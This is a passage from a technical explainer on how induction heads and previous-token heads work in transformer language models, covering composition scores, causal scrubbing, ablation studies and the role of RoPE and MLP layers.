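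The circuit can also work on text unlike the training data because it doesn't rely on a fixed list of token pairs. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes the rule as applying regardless of what the two tokens are. It only requires that earlier sequences in the text are likely to occur again.

### The matching term in the QK circuit

In the second layer, both stream vectors in the attention score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$ include the outputs of the first-layer heads as well as a token embedding. With 12 heads in the first layer, each vector is a sum of 13 parts, so the product expands into 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues write each term as $A_q \otimes A_k \otimes W$. $A_q$ describes how information moved between positions before it entered the query, $A_k$ does the same for the key, and $W$ gives the score for each pair of tokens whose information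 reaches the query and key by these routes.

The induction circuit needs only one of these terms:

$$\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{\text{prev}} \otimes W, \qquad W = W_E^\top\, W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, W_E$$

The identity, $\mathrm{Id}$, means that the query uses the token at its own position. $A^{\text{prev}}$ is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, so the key uses the token one position back. The term's contribution to the score is

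$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k \le j} A^{\text{prev}}_{jk}\; t_i^\top W\, t_k \;\approx\; t_i^\top W\, t_{j-1}$$

where the approximation holds if the previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on position $j-1$. Because $t_i$ and $t_{j-1}$ are one-hot vectors, the result is a single entry of $W$, in the row of the present token and the column of the token before position $j$.

For the circuit to work, the largest entry in each row of $W$ must lie on the diagonal, where a token is matched with itself. If the largest entry in row "b" were in column "a", the head would attend to tokens that follow "a" after seeing "b", and in "a b c a b" it would predict another "b".

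$W$ cannot be an exact identity matrix. It has about 50,000 rows and columns, but its rank is at most the dimension of the heads it passes through, typically 64 in the 2021 models. Each token only has to match itself better than it matches the others, so similar tokens can partly match. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) measures this condition with a "token matching ratio", based on whether an identical token, out of all tokens, produces the strongest second-layer attention through the path from the first head's OV circuit to the second head's QK circuit.

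The previous-token head also has to be precise. Let $W$ have 6 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and ignore all other terms. With perfect previous-token attention, the induction head at the final "b" of "a b c a b" puts 99 percent of its weight on "c". Suppose instead that the previous-token head puts 60 percent of its weight on the previous token and 40 percent on the current one. The keys at both copies of "b" then partly match the query, and the weight on "c" falls to about 60 percent. Doubling the entries of $W$ would raise it to about 85 percent.

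Some two-layer models can reach the same result through Q-composition, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes. A first-layer "duplicate token" head attends from the current token to its earlier copy and retrieves that copy's position. The second-layer head uses this position in its query to attend to the next position. This requires position information in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues added position information only to the query and key inputs in their models, which ruled this method out.

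### Evidence from the weights and from behaviour

Elhage and colleagues began with the weights, by measuring how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. For K-composition the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\, W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} \rVert_F \; \lVert W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

where $h_1$ is the earlier head, $h_2$ the later one, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the later head ignores every direction in which the earlier head writes, and it cannot exceed one. For Q-composition, the transpose of $W^{h_2}_{QK}$ replaces that matrix, and for V-composition $W^{h_2}_{OV}$ does. Random matrices also score above zero, so the team subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

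The only notable composition in the model Elhage and colleagues analysed was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the present token and the one two positions back. Most of the other heads took part in no notable composition, so the researchers treated them as a larger collection of skip-trigram heads.

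A high composition score shows that a connection is large, but not that the model uses it, so the case for the induction circuit needs evidence beyond the scores. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer model with an MLP layer, where the largest weight on the direct path from the token "IN" promoted "utions", although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. Such weights can arise because many connections share a residual stream with few dimensions, as they also do in attention-only models.

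Some of that evidence is behavioural. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the suspected induction heads often attended to earlier copies of the token that came next, for instance within the repeated name "Dursley". To test whether the heads were relying on familiar word sequences, Elhage and colleagues drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the resulting sequence three times, so that only the repetition made the next token predictable. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one.

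Elhage and colleagues then checked the weights with the eigenvalue test they had used for copying. The theory requires two matrices to relate tokens to themselves: $W$, which does the matching, and the induction head's OV circuit, which does the copying. In every induction head, the eigenvalues of both were overwhelmingly positive. The researchers had selected these heads for their large K-composition, and they considered whether this made the result circular. The selection did not guarantee positive eigenvalues, because a large product of matrices can just as easily have negative ones, and it did not involve the OV circuits at all. As with copying, positive eigenvalues show only that tokens match themselves on average.

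Olsson and colleagues later compared behavioural evidence with evidence from the weights in small attention-only models. They gave each head a prefix-matching score, which measures how strongly the head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token in repeated random text. This score correlated well with the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the head's previous-token QK term, so in these models it is a reasonable substitute for analysing the weights.

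### Testing whether V-composition matters

The individual V-composition scores were small, but a model with 12 heads in each layer has 144 possible virtual heads, and many small effects could add up. Elhage and colleagues measured their combined effect by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed, but add no head's output to the stream. The loss now reflects the direct path alone. Save the output that each head would have added.
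3. Run it with the same patterns, and have each head add the output saved in step 2. These outputs depend only on token embeddings, so the run includes paths through one head but none through two. Save the heads' new outputs.
4. Run it once more, adding the outputs from step 3. This restores the paths through two heads.

All the virtual heads together account for the drop in loss between the last two runs, which was small. Among the paths through a single head, those in the second layer mattered more than those in the first. Fixed attention patterns already contain the effects of Q- and K-composition, so the test is not evidence against the induction circuit. The result suggests that the previous-token head matters mainly by influencing where later heads attend.

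### The correction to the composition scores

After publication, the team found a bug in the library they had written to speed up calculations with these matrices. The code computed norms after moving a factor from one end of a matrix product to the other. This is safe for traces and non-zero eigenvalues, but not for the Frobenius norm, as a small case shows:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

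Both products have only zero eigenvalues, but their norms are 0 and 1.

For K-composition, the faulty score measured how much the later head's query drew on the directions the earlier head wrote to. An induction head should do this with the output of a previous-token head. The score therefore responded strongly to induction circuits and filtered out other kinds of composition, which made the model look simpler than it was.

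The bug affected only the diagram of composition scores, so the eigenvalue results and the test of V-composition still hold. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere, mainly because two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. A single first-layer head therefore does not supply everything the induction heads need.

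### Longer matches and redundant heads

A head that attends further back could let an induction head match more than one token. In the text "x b c … y b d … x b", the simple circuit supports "c" and "d" equally because both follow an earlier "b", although only "c" follows "x b". Elhage and colleagues had already suggested, for other two-layer models, a term of the form $A^{-1} \otimes A^{-2} \otimes W$, whose patterns attend one and two tokens back. At the last "b", this term puts the preceding "x" into the query. At "c", it puts the token two back, also "x", into the key. This match raises the score of "c" but not of "d", which has "y" two tokens before it. It is less certain whether the additional head in the corrected diagram serves this purpose, though the team considered it consistent with such circuits.

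*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves by construction that two layers are enough to match any fixed number of tokens, $k$. At each position, one first-layer head summarises the latest $k$ tokens, including the current one, and another summarises the $k$ tokens before the current one. The second-layer head compares the first kind of summary at the last position with the second kind at every other position. However, the construction also uses MLP layers and layer normalization to prepare the summaries for comparison.

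Trained models tend towards softer matching. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) found that two-layer transformers trained on synthetic sequences weighed matches on more than one preceding token, so partial matches still had some influence. Ordinary full models also favour longer matches. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), tokens that followed a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as those that followed a single-token match.

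Models also tend to learn more copies of the circuit than they need. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model on sequences of two labeled handwritten characters followed by a third from one of the same two classes. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to find the matching character and copy its label.

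All eight second-layer heads showed some induction behaviour. Accuracy stayed at about 98 percent without the strongest head, and also with it as the only second-layer head. Three first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads on its own. Models trained with a single active second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly, so the redundancy was not necessary. Singh and colleagues warn that when heads are redundant, removing one at a time can make an important head look useless.

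Their task rewards only induction, which may encourage this redundancy, but models trained on language also have multiple copies. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a two-layer attention-only language model with two previous-token heads and two induction heads. One induction head developed several thousand training steps after the other.

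### How much the simple account explains

Olsson and colleagues wrote that the 2021 work gave a "near-complete account" of how these small models function. Two later experiments quantified the part of that account about induction.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained its own two-layer attention-only models and reliably found the circuit, often with one head of each kind. Adam Scherlis reported the results in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. The Redwood team replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised rule and measured how much of the head's usefulness survived:

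$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{idealised}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $L$ is the model's loss under that condition. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 percent for the previous-token head. For the induction head, the rule was to attend to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the present token, and this recovered about 65 percent. Adding matches two tokens long recovered another 10 percent, which left about a quarter unexplained.

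This experiment concerns where the heads attend. It kept the trained OV circuits and did not examine how the induction head arrives at its attention pattern. Scherlis reported that, as expected, K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit. The previous-token head's OV matrix copied tokens into a new set of directions, and the induction head's QK matrix mapped them back to the usual embedding.

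One study tested the circuit's wiring using a method called causal scrubbing. Researchers state which inputs to a component matter, then replace all its other inputs with activations from an unrelated text. If their account is right, the loss should barely change. The study applied this method to two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, and scored only predictions made after tokens for which induction is often useful. Feeding the induction heads entirely from unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this increase.

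| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: queries and values from raw embeddings, keys from the previous-token head | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also heads that attend to copies of the present token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
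| Also some exceptions in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

When the researchers tested the three parts of the simple account together, it recovered only 35 percent. Some co-authors of the 2022 paper, asked beforehand, guessed roughly this figure, so people who knew these heads well did not expect the account to be complete. In every row, the joint figure is within about two points of the product of the three separate ones (for the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36). Moderate errors in the queries, keys and values therefore seem to compound into a large one.

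The queries were the weakest part, because the induction head reads the present token's vector after first-layer heads have changed it. Three of those heads mostly attended to copies of the present token, wherever those were in the text. A first-layer head reads only embeddings, so attending to another copy of a token has the same effect as attending to the token itself. These three heads therefore transform each token's vector predictably, and the induction head's weights have adapted to the transformed version. Treating the three heads as if they always attended to the present token raised the figure for queries from 87 to 97 percent.

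The previous-token head did not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the tokenizer split the curly apostrophe into two tokens, it skipped both and attended from "ve" to "I". After "a" or "an", it attended two tokens back. Accounting for a few such exceptions brought the total to 89 percent. A looser account, which left the previous-token head and the three self-attending heads unaltered, reached 91 percent but was less specific about what those heads do.

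Redwood's 65 percent comes from testing a rule for where the head attends, while the 35 percent from causal scrubbing comes from testing a claim about which inputs produce the head's behaviour. The two figures also come from different models and selections of text, so they are not competing estimates. Both leave a substantial remainder, even though the models have no MLP layers. In these models, longer matches, irregular previous-token heads and queries that differ from raw embeddings all reduce the fit of the simple account. When that account fits a full model imperfectly, MLP layers therefore cannot account for all of the gap.

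## The same two heads in models with MLP layers

The weight analysis that explained the induction circuit in attention-only models did not carry over to models with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues, who studied 34 transformers of both kinds, wrote in 2022 that they were "unable to reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers". They therefore defined induction heads by behaviour alone, whereas Elhage and colleagues had used the term loosely for heads that shared a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms.

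### A definition based on behaviour

To qualify, a head must do two things when the model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

To score prefix matching, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and gave the model the sequence four times in a row. The score is the average share of a token's attention that goes to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. To score copying, they multiplied the head's output by the unembedding matrix, which gives the head's direct effect on each logit. They then compared the increase in the attended token's logit with the increase across all the tokens in the sequence. The score runs from −1, when the head raises only other tokens' logits, to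 1, when it raises only the attended token's.

Elhage and colleagues had used repeated random tokens only to check heads they had picked out by their weights. Using this check as the definition has the advantage of working the same way in models of any size, with or without MLP layers.

The definition does not specify how a head produces the behaviour, so a head could pass both tests without reading anything from a previous-token head. Finding induction heads in a full model therefore shows that they behave like those in the small models, but not that they are connected to earlier heads in the same way.

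The copying score also covers only the direct path to the logits, but later heads and MLP layers may help turn a head's output into a prediction. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, and Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to process its output. In models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, meaning that these heads lowered the logit of the token they attended to. These heads don't meet the definition of induction heads, and their purpose remained unexplained.

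The number of induction heads in a model depends on the cutoff used to define them. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) measured how many times more attention a head gave to the token after the earlier copy than to other positions. In Pythia 1B, 3 heads exceeded a ratio of 50, 6 exceeded 30 and 11 exceeded 10. Removing the first 3 heads cut accuracy on an induction test from 4.05 percent to 0.25 percent, but accuracy reached zero only when all 11 were removed, so the heads with lower ratios mattered too. In OLMo 1B, an open model of similar size, removing just two heads had nearly the full effect.

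Larger models may also spread induction over more heads. Xu found 11 heads with a ratio above 50 in Pythia 410M and 6 in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. The strongest head, however, had a ratio of 203 in the larger model and 681 in the smaller one. Removing three heads from Pythia 410M left some induction, while removing all 11 eliminated it. The two models were trained on different data, so size may not be the only cause.

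Olsson and colleagues checked their scores against the weights only in small attention-only models. In those models, the copying score correlated well with the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues in a head's OV circuit, and the prefix-matching score correlated well with the QK trace. They also computed the QK trace for small models with MLP layers, by building the matching matrix for the path through each earlier head and giving more weight to heads that consistently attended to the previous token.

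This calculation starts from raw token embeddings and follows only paths through attention heads. In a model with MLP layers, it omits everything those layers add to the queries and keys, including the first MLP layer's changes to each token's vector. A low trace could therefore mean either that a head does not match tokens or that it matches vectors an MLP layer has transformed.

### Where induction heads sit

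The 2022 study's small models with and without MLP layers had the same width and number of heads, so they can be compared fairly directly. Induction heads formed in the last layer of the attention-only models, but mostly in the second-to-last layer of the five- and six-layer models with MLPs.

Induction heads appeared even earlier in the network in larger models with MLP layers. Most of those in the 24-layer and 40-layer models were in the first half. This shift cannot be attributed to MLP layers alone, because the larger models were also deeper and usually wider, had improved training data, and included some heads that could attend only to nearby tokens. The study had no attention-only model with more than six layers for comparison. The circuit needs only two attention layers, so a deep model can complete it early and have many layers left in which to use the result.

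Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural criterion to the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, he reported likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards, including one in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and one in layer 12 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. When the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book appeared a second time in the input, in these heads nearly every token attended to the token that had followed it the first time.

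Models with the same number of layers also differ. Xu located the strongest induction heads in three 16-layer models, counting layers from zero:

| Model | Layers containing the strongest induction heads |
|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4 and 7 |
| OLMo 1B | 2, 4 and 12 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5, 7, 9 and 12 |

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP parameters for each token. With only one training run of each model, it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from architecture or chance. Xu also trained an eight-layer model six times on a related task, recalling a code word from earlier in the text. The heads that Xu's method picked out were all in the first layer in one run, and in the last three layers in the other five.

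A different attention design may concentrate induction heads in one layer. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced to save memory, compresses the information for all the keys and values in a layer into one small vector per token. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model with this design and 114 million parameters. All five induction heads they detected were in layer 12, and the strongest previous-token heads were in layers 2, 3 and 10, early enough for the induction heads to use their output. *Through the Bottleneck* suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient to put induction heads in one layer.

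This evidence is weak. S and colleagues compared their model with the 2022 findings rather than with an ordinary model trained in the same way. The five heads had induction scores of only 0.19 to 0.25, measured on short children's stories, where a head can attend to the right word for reasons other than induction. S and colleagues also did not test the model without these heads.

Models that have another way to copy tokens may need fewer induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in component for copying tokens from the context. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and one of the four usually did most of the induction.

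The first step of the circuit can also change. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In small models of this type, *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found two important first-layer heads, one attending from the hidden token to its left neighbour and one to its right. The induction heads in the next layer use the output of both. Removing either first-layer head shifted the prediction towards the token favoured by the other.

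### Removing the previous-token heads

If models with MLP layers use the same circuit, induction should fail when their previous-token heads are missing. Xu tested this in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contained a random pair, "A B", and ended with a second "A". The model was correct if it ranked "B" first.

Xu zeroed the outputs of the heads that attended mainly to the previous token, with a ratio of at least 100. As a control, Xu reported the accuracy after removing random heads. Accuracy is the percentage of correct predictions.

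| Model | Previous-token heads removed | All heads present | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05 | 0.00 | 4.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in all three models, as expected if induction depends on previous-token heads, but it was very low to begin with. Random guessing among the 9,900 possible tokens would succeed about 0.01 percent of the time. All three models initially did much better than that, but OLMo 1B's 1 percent accuracy amounts to only 20 correct answers. The test may be hard because a single earlier pair is a weak cue, whereas in a long repeated passage each new token is further evidence that the repetition is continuing.

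The controls also have problems. All three control figures are identical to those Xu reports for a separate experiment, which removed only three or four induction heads. The two experiments removed different numbers of heads, so they should have had different controls. These figures therefore probably do not come from a properly matched control. In OLMoE, removing random heads eliminated almost three quarters of the original accuracy.

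The effect of removing random heads can depend heavily on which heads are chosen, so a single control is weak evidence about Pythia 1B. Xu repeated the control in this model with nine random selections for a larger set of induction heads. Accuracy ranged from 0.65 percent to 36.05 percent, compared with 4.05 percent with all heads present. Some random removals therefore greatly improved induction, and Xu could not find a consistent explanation.

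In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, some of the previous-token heads were also among the induction heads that Xu had identified, so removing the previous-token heads would have harmed induction even if the two kinds of head had no connection. The two groups were fully separate only in Pythia 1B, so its fall from 4.05 percent to zero is the most informative of the three results, despite the unstable control.

Removing a head is a less specific test than cutting its connection to an induction head, because it deprives every later component, including MLP layers, of the head's output. Olsson and colleagues described two ways this can mislead. Removing a head can shift the inputs to MLP neurons and disrupt them, even if the head had no meaningful role. It can also have little effect when an MLP layer uses two heads but works reasonably well with only one.

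Xu's experiment supports the view that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but it does not show whether the previous-token heads' information reaches the induction heads through K-composition or through an MLP layer. A more precise test would distinguish these routes by removing the previous-token heads' output only from the induction heads' keys, then checking where the induction heads attend.

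The effects of removing single heads suggest that these heads are partly redundant or have more than one role. In the 124-million-parameter model, whose accuracy was 16.1 percent before any removal, removing any one of three induction heads lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered it by at most 1 point. Singh and colleagues had found in an attention-only model that several previous-token heads could each support the strongest induction heads, so the small effect of removing one does not mean that previous-token heads are unimportant as a group.

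### A second mechanism in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues reported evidence that GPT-2 also produces induction through a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism, which passes on the position of an earlier token instead of its identity. This is the Q-composition method already described for some two-layer models. In the text "a b c a b", the earlier head copies the position of the first "b", 2, into the residual stream at the second "b". The induction head adds one and attends to position 3, which contains "c".

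GPT-2 can do this because it adds a learned position vector to every token embedding. A simplified case shows how a matrix can move a position forward. Suppose that part of the vector for position $m$ is a point on a circle,

$$p_m = (\cos \theta m,\ \sin \theta m)$$

and that $R$ is the matrix that rotates a point by the angle $\theta$. Then $R\,p_2 = p_3$. If the induction head compares the rotated vector with the position vector of each possible target, the score for position $m$ is

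$$(R\,p_2)^\top p_m = \cos\big(\theta(3 - m)\big)$$

This is largest at $m = 3$, provided $\theta$ is small enough that the rotation does not complete a full turn within the text. The head can use the same matrix for any starting position.

The behavioural definition does not distinguish the pointer mechanism from the previous-token circuit, because the induction head attends to the same token and copies it in both cases. Removing heads could help to tell them apart, since the pointer mechanism should still work without the previous-token heads but fail without the heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Olsson and colleagues gave no figures for how much of GPT-2's induction uses each mechanism.

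The difference comes from how a model represents position, not from its MLP layers. Pythia and OLMo use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each head's queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. Like the attention-only models of 2021, neither adds position vectors to the residual stream.

A model with RoPE can still have some position information in its residual stream. S and colleagues divided texts into 16 sections and trained a linear classifier to tell from the stream which section a token was in. At layer 12 of their RoPE model, the classifier was right 37 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. This signal is too coarse to identify a particular token, but there might be a more precise one that they did not test for.

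### Why composition scores become noisy

Composition scores had helped Elhage and colleagues find the connection between the previous-token head and the induction heads in the two-layer attention-only model. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried the same scores on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. Pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than pairs involving random heads.

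A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs in which one head could read from another, whereas GPT-2 small has 9,504, so a few unrelated pairs will have high scores by chance. The scores also describe only the direct connection between two heads, so they miss information that an MLP layer transforms between them.

A further problem is that a composition score averages over everything two heads read and write. Each head in GPT-2 small can write to at most 64 directions in a stream with 768 dimensions. Suppose two heads use 64 directions each, all equally strong. If these directions are unrelated, the typical score is $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. If one direction matches perfectly and the rest remain unrelated, the heads have a perfect channel between them, but the score rises only to about 0.039.

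Merullo and colleagues separated the directions with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each part reads from one direction, $v_k$, and writes to one direction, $u_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$. They calculated a separate composition score for each part. In the example above, the part that writes to the matching direction would score $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, more than three times the 0.036 expected for an unrelated part.

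This worked for two of the three kinds of composition. The test cases came mostly from a task with sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Heads called inhibition heads use Q-composition to make a later head attend less to the repeated name. In each inhibition head, one part dominated the score, in one case at five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. For V-composition, two parts of a head that detects repeated tokens stood out in the same way.

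These channels also affected the model's behaviour. Deleting the highest-scoring part of an inhibition head usually weakened the later head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 percent. Changing the strength of that part could determine whether the later head avoided the first or the second name in the sentence. The weights contained real connections that the raw scores had not revealed.

The method did not recover the connection that matters most for induction. Merullo and colleagues examined K-composition between a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5, and found no part that stood out. This may be because a previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which probably requires many directions, so no single one would dominate. An inhibition head, by contrast, can indicate "first name" or "second name" with a single number.

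Merullo and colleagues also could not cleanly apply Q- and K-composition scores to models that use RoPE. RoPE inserts a rotation between the query and key matrices that depends on the distance between two tokens, so these models have no single fixed $W_{QK}$ from which to calculate the scores.

### Tracing signals on a particular prompt

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) looked for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another on a given prompt. Like earlier researchers, they took candidate directions from the QK matrix, but they also ran the model and used the vectors in the residual stream to find which of those directions were in use.

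The follow-up by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, makes the calculation more precise. The singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$ splits the attention score, before the softmax, into separate terms. The stream at the present position is also a sum, $x_i = \sum_m o_m$, where $o_m$ is the output of one earlier head or MLP layer, or the token embedding. Together these give

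$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_m \sum_k \sigma_k\, (o_m^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_j)$$

Each term measures how much one component contributes to the query through one direction. A similar expansion applies to the keys. This accounts for the whole score even in a model with MLP layers, because an MLP layer's output is one more vector in the sum.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so even a large term has no effect if it raises every position's score equally. Franco and colleagues therefore estimate how much each term affects the final attention weight. They remove the most important terms one by one until the weight drops below a chosen threshold, then do the same for the earlier heads that supplied the signals in those terms. To handle RoPE, they apply the rotations to the token vectors first, which leaves a single matrix to decompose for each head.

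On the name-completion task and two others, most of the signals Franco and colleagues found used just one direction. Their circuits were also much smaller than those from the 2025 method. For name completion, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, a larger Google model. They then had a language model describe each signal from examples of text where it was strong. By their statistical test, 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful description, but only 31 percent of those in Gemma-2 2B did.

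These results show that readable channels between heads still exist in models with MLP layers. The method helps establish which heads are connected, but it requires a prompt as well as the weights, whereas in 2021 researchers could read a mechanism in attention-only models from the weights alone. None of the three tasks was plain induction on repeated random tokens, so the results do not show how well the method isolates the many-dimensional signal that a previous-token head may send.

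The method also cannot trace a signal back through an MLP layer. For the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Franco and colleagues found that MLP layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B wrote a signal at "is" that caused a head in the next layer to attend to "Dallas". That head helped produce the answer, "Austin". The method identifies the signal and the head that reads it, but not the inputs that led the MLP layer to produce it.

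## What MLP layers supply to the attention heads after them

In Gemma-2 2B, an MLP layer produced the signal that made one head attend to "Dallas". MLP layers can also write a fixed vector that lets heads attend by position, and they change the vectors that represent individual tokens. In theory, they can reduce the number of heads a model needs to match several tokens at once.

### A fixed vector for attending by position

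A previous-token head has to attend one position back, whatever the tokens are. In the attention-only models of 2021, queries and keys received position information directly. RoPE only rotates each query and key, so the attention score depends on the contents of the two vectors as well as the distance between their positions. A head can therefore attend by distance alone only if, before rotation, its queries are the same at every position and so are its keys. This requires some vector that is present in the residual stream at every position.

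Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, traced this vector to the first MLP layer (MLP0). They used a Llama-style model with 12 layers and 127 million parameters, trained on 100 million words of English. They changed the output of parts of the first layer and measured the effect on copying and on two later heads. The table gives the previous-token head's average attention to the preceding token in repeated random text, and the induction head's prefix-matching score. Layers are numbered from zero.

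| Change in layer 0 | Previous-token head (layer 1) | Induction head (layer 5) | Copying loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.70 | 6.2 |
| MLP0's output set to zero | 0.03 | 0.03 | 11.5 |
| MLP0's output replaced by its average | 1.00 | 0.80 | 7.8 |
| Attention output set to zero | 1.00 | 0.22 | 11.6 |

Setting MLP0's output to zero disabled both heads, but replacing it with its average did not. The average is the same vector at every position, so both heads could attend to the right place without MLP0's token-specific output. Copying depended partly on that token-specific output, because using the average instead of zero removed only about 70 percent of the increase in loss.

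The last row of the table shows a different dependence. Three attention heads in layer 0 attend mostly to the current token and write an amplified copy of it into the residual stream. The induction head needs this copy to match tokens, but the previous-token head does not need it.

The result also shows how much the ablation method matters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) warned in *Interpretability in the Wild* that later components may rely on a component's average output as an implicit bias, so they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros. A researcher who only set MLP0 to zero might conclude that previous-token heads need a complicated computation about tokens, when a fixed vector is enough.

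A fixed vector also fits easily into the 2021 algebra. Once measured, it is one known term added to the residual stream, and path expansion can carry it forward like any other term. This part of MLP0's output therefore does not make the previous-token head harder to interpret.

### How the head turns a constant into a position

RoPE divides each query and key in this model into 32 pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. If the query and key are constant, the score for a key $\Delta$ positions back is

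$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_{p=1}^{32} A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p)$$

where $\theta_p$ is the rotation of pair $p$ per position, $A_p$ is its strength and $\varphi_p$ is the angle by which the key leads the query. Setting $\varphi_p = \theta_p$ makes every term peak at $\Delta = 1$, the previous token.

One pair would not be enough to pick out the previous token. The fastest pair turns by one radian per position, so its term, $\cos(\Delta - 1)$, equals 1 at one position back but rises again to 0.96 at seven positions back. Pairs with different speeds peak together only at the previous token. In the trained head, 97 to 98 percent of the queries and keys was constant across tokens, and most of this constant part came from MLP0. When Fittschen and colleagues removed the eight fastest pairs, attention to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.08.

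The slowest pairs have another use. They hardly rotate over short distances, so they add nearly the same negative amount to the score of every nearby key. Adding an equal amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, but the constant vector is stronger at some positions than at others, and a key's score grows in proportion to the vector's strength at that position.

Suppose the fast pairs give a score of 10 at one position back and 6 at two positions back. If the vector is twice as strong two positions back, the score there becomes 12, and the head attends to the wrong token. If the slow pairs first subtract 6 from both scores, they become 4 and 0, and doubling the 0 leaves it at 0. Removing the slow pairs from the trained head reduced its attention to the previous token to 0.75.

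Induction heads, which match tokens by content, mostly use the slow pairs, because a match should count at any distance. In the layer-5 induction head, 88 percent of the key arrived through two previous-token heads. Setting both heads' outputs to zero cut the induction head's prefix-matching score from 0.70 to 0.01.

This result is stronger evidence for the two-head wiring than Xu's removal experiments because it shows that the induction head stops attending to the right position. But the experiment, like Xu's, removed the previous-token heads' output from every later component.

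### How a gated MLP layer produces the constant

MLP layers in GPT-2 have bias terms, so they can write a constant directly. The Llama design has no biases and has to produce one from its inputs. Each neuron in a gated MLP layer multiplies two readings of the stream:

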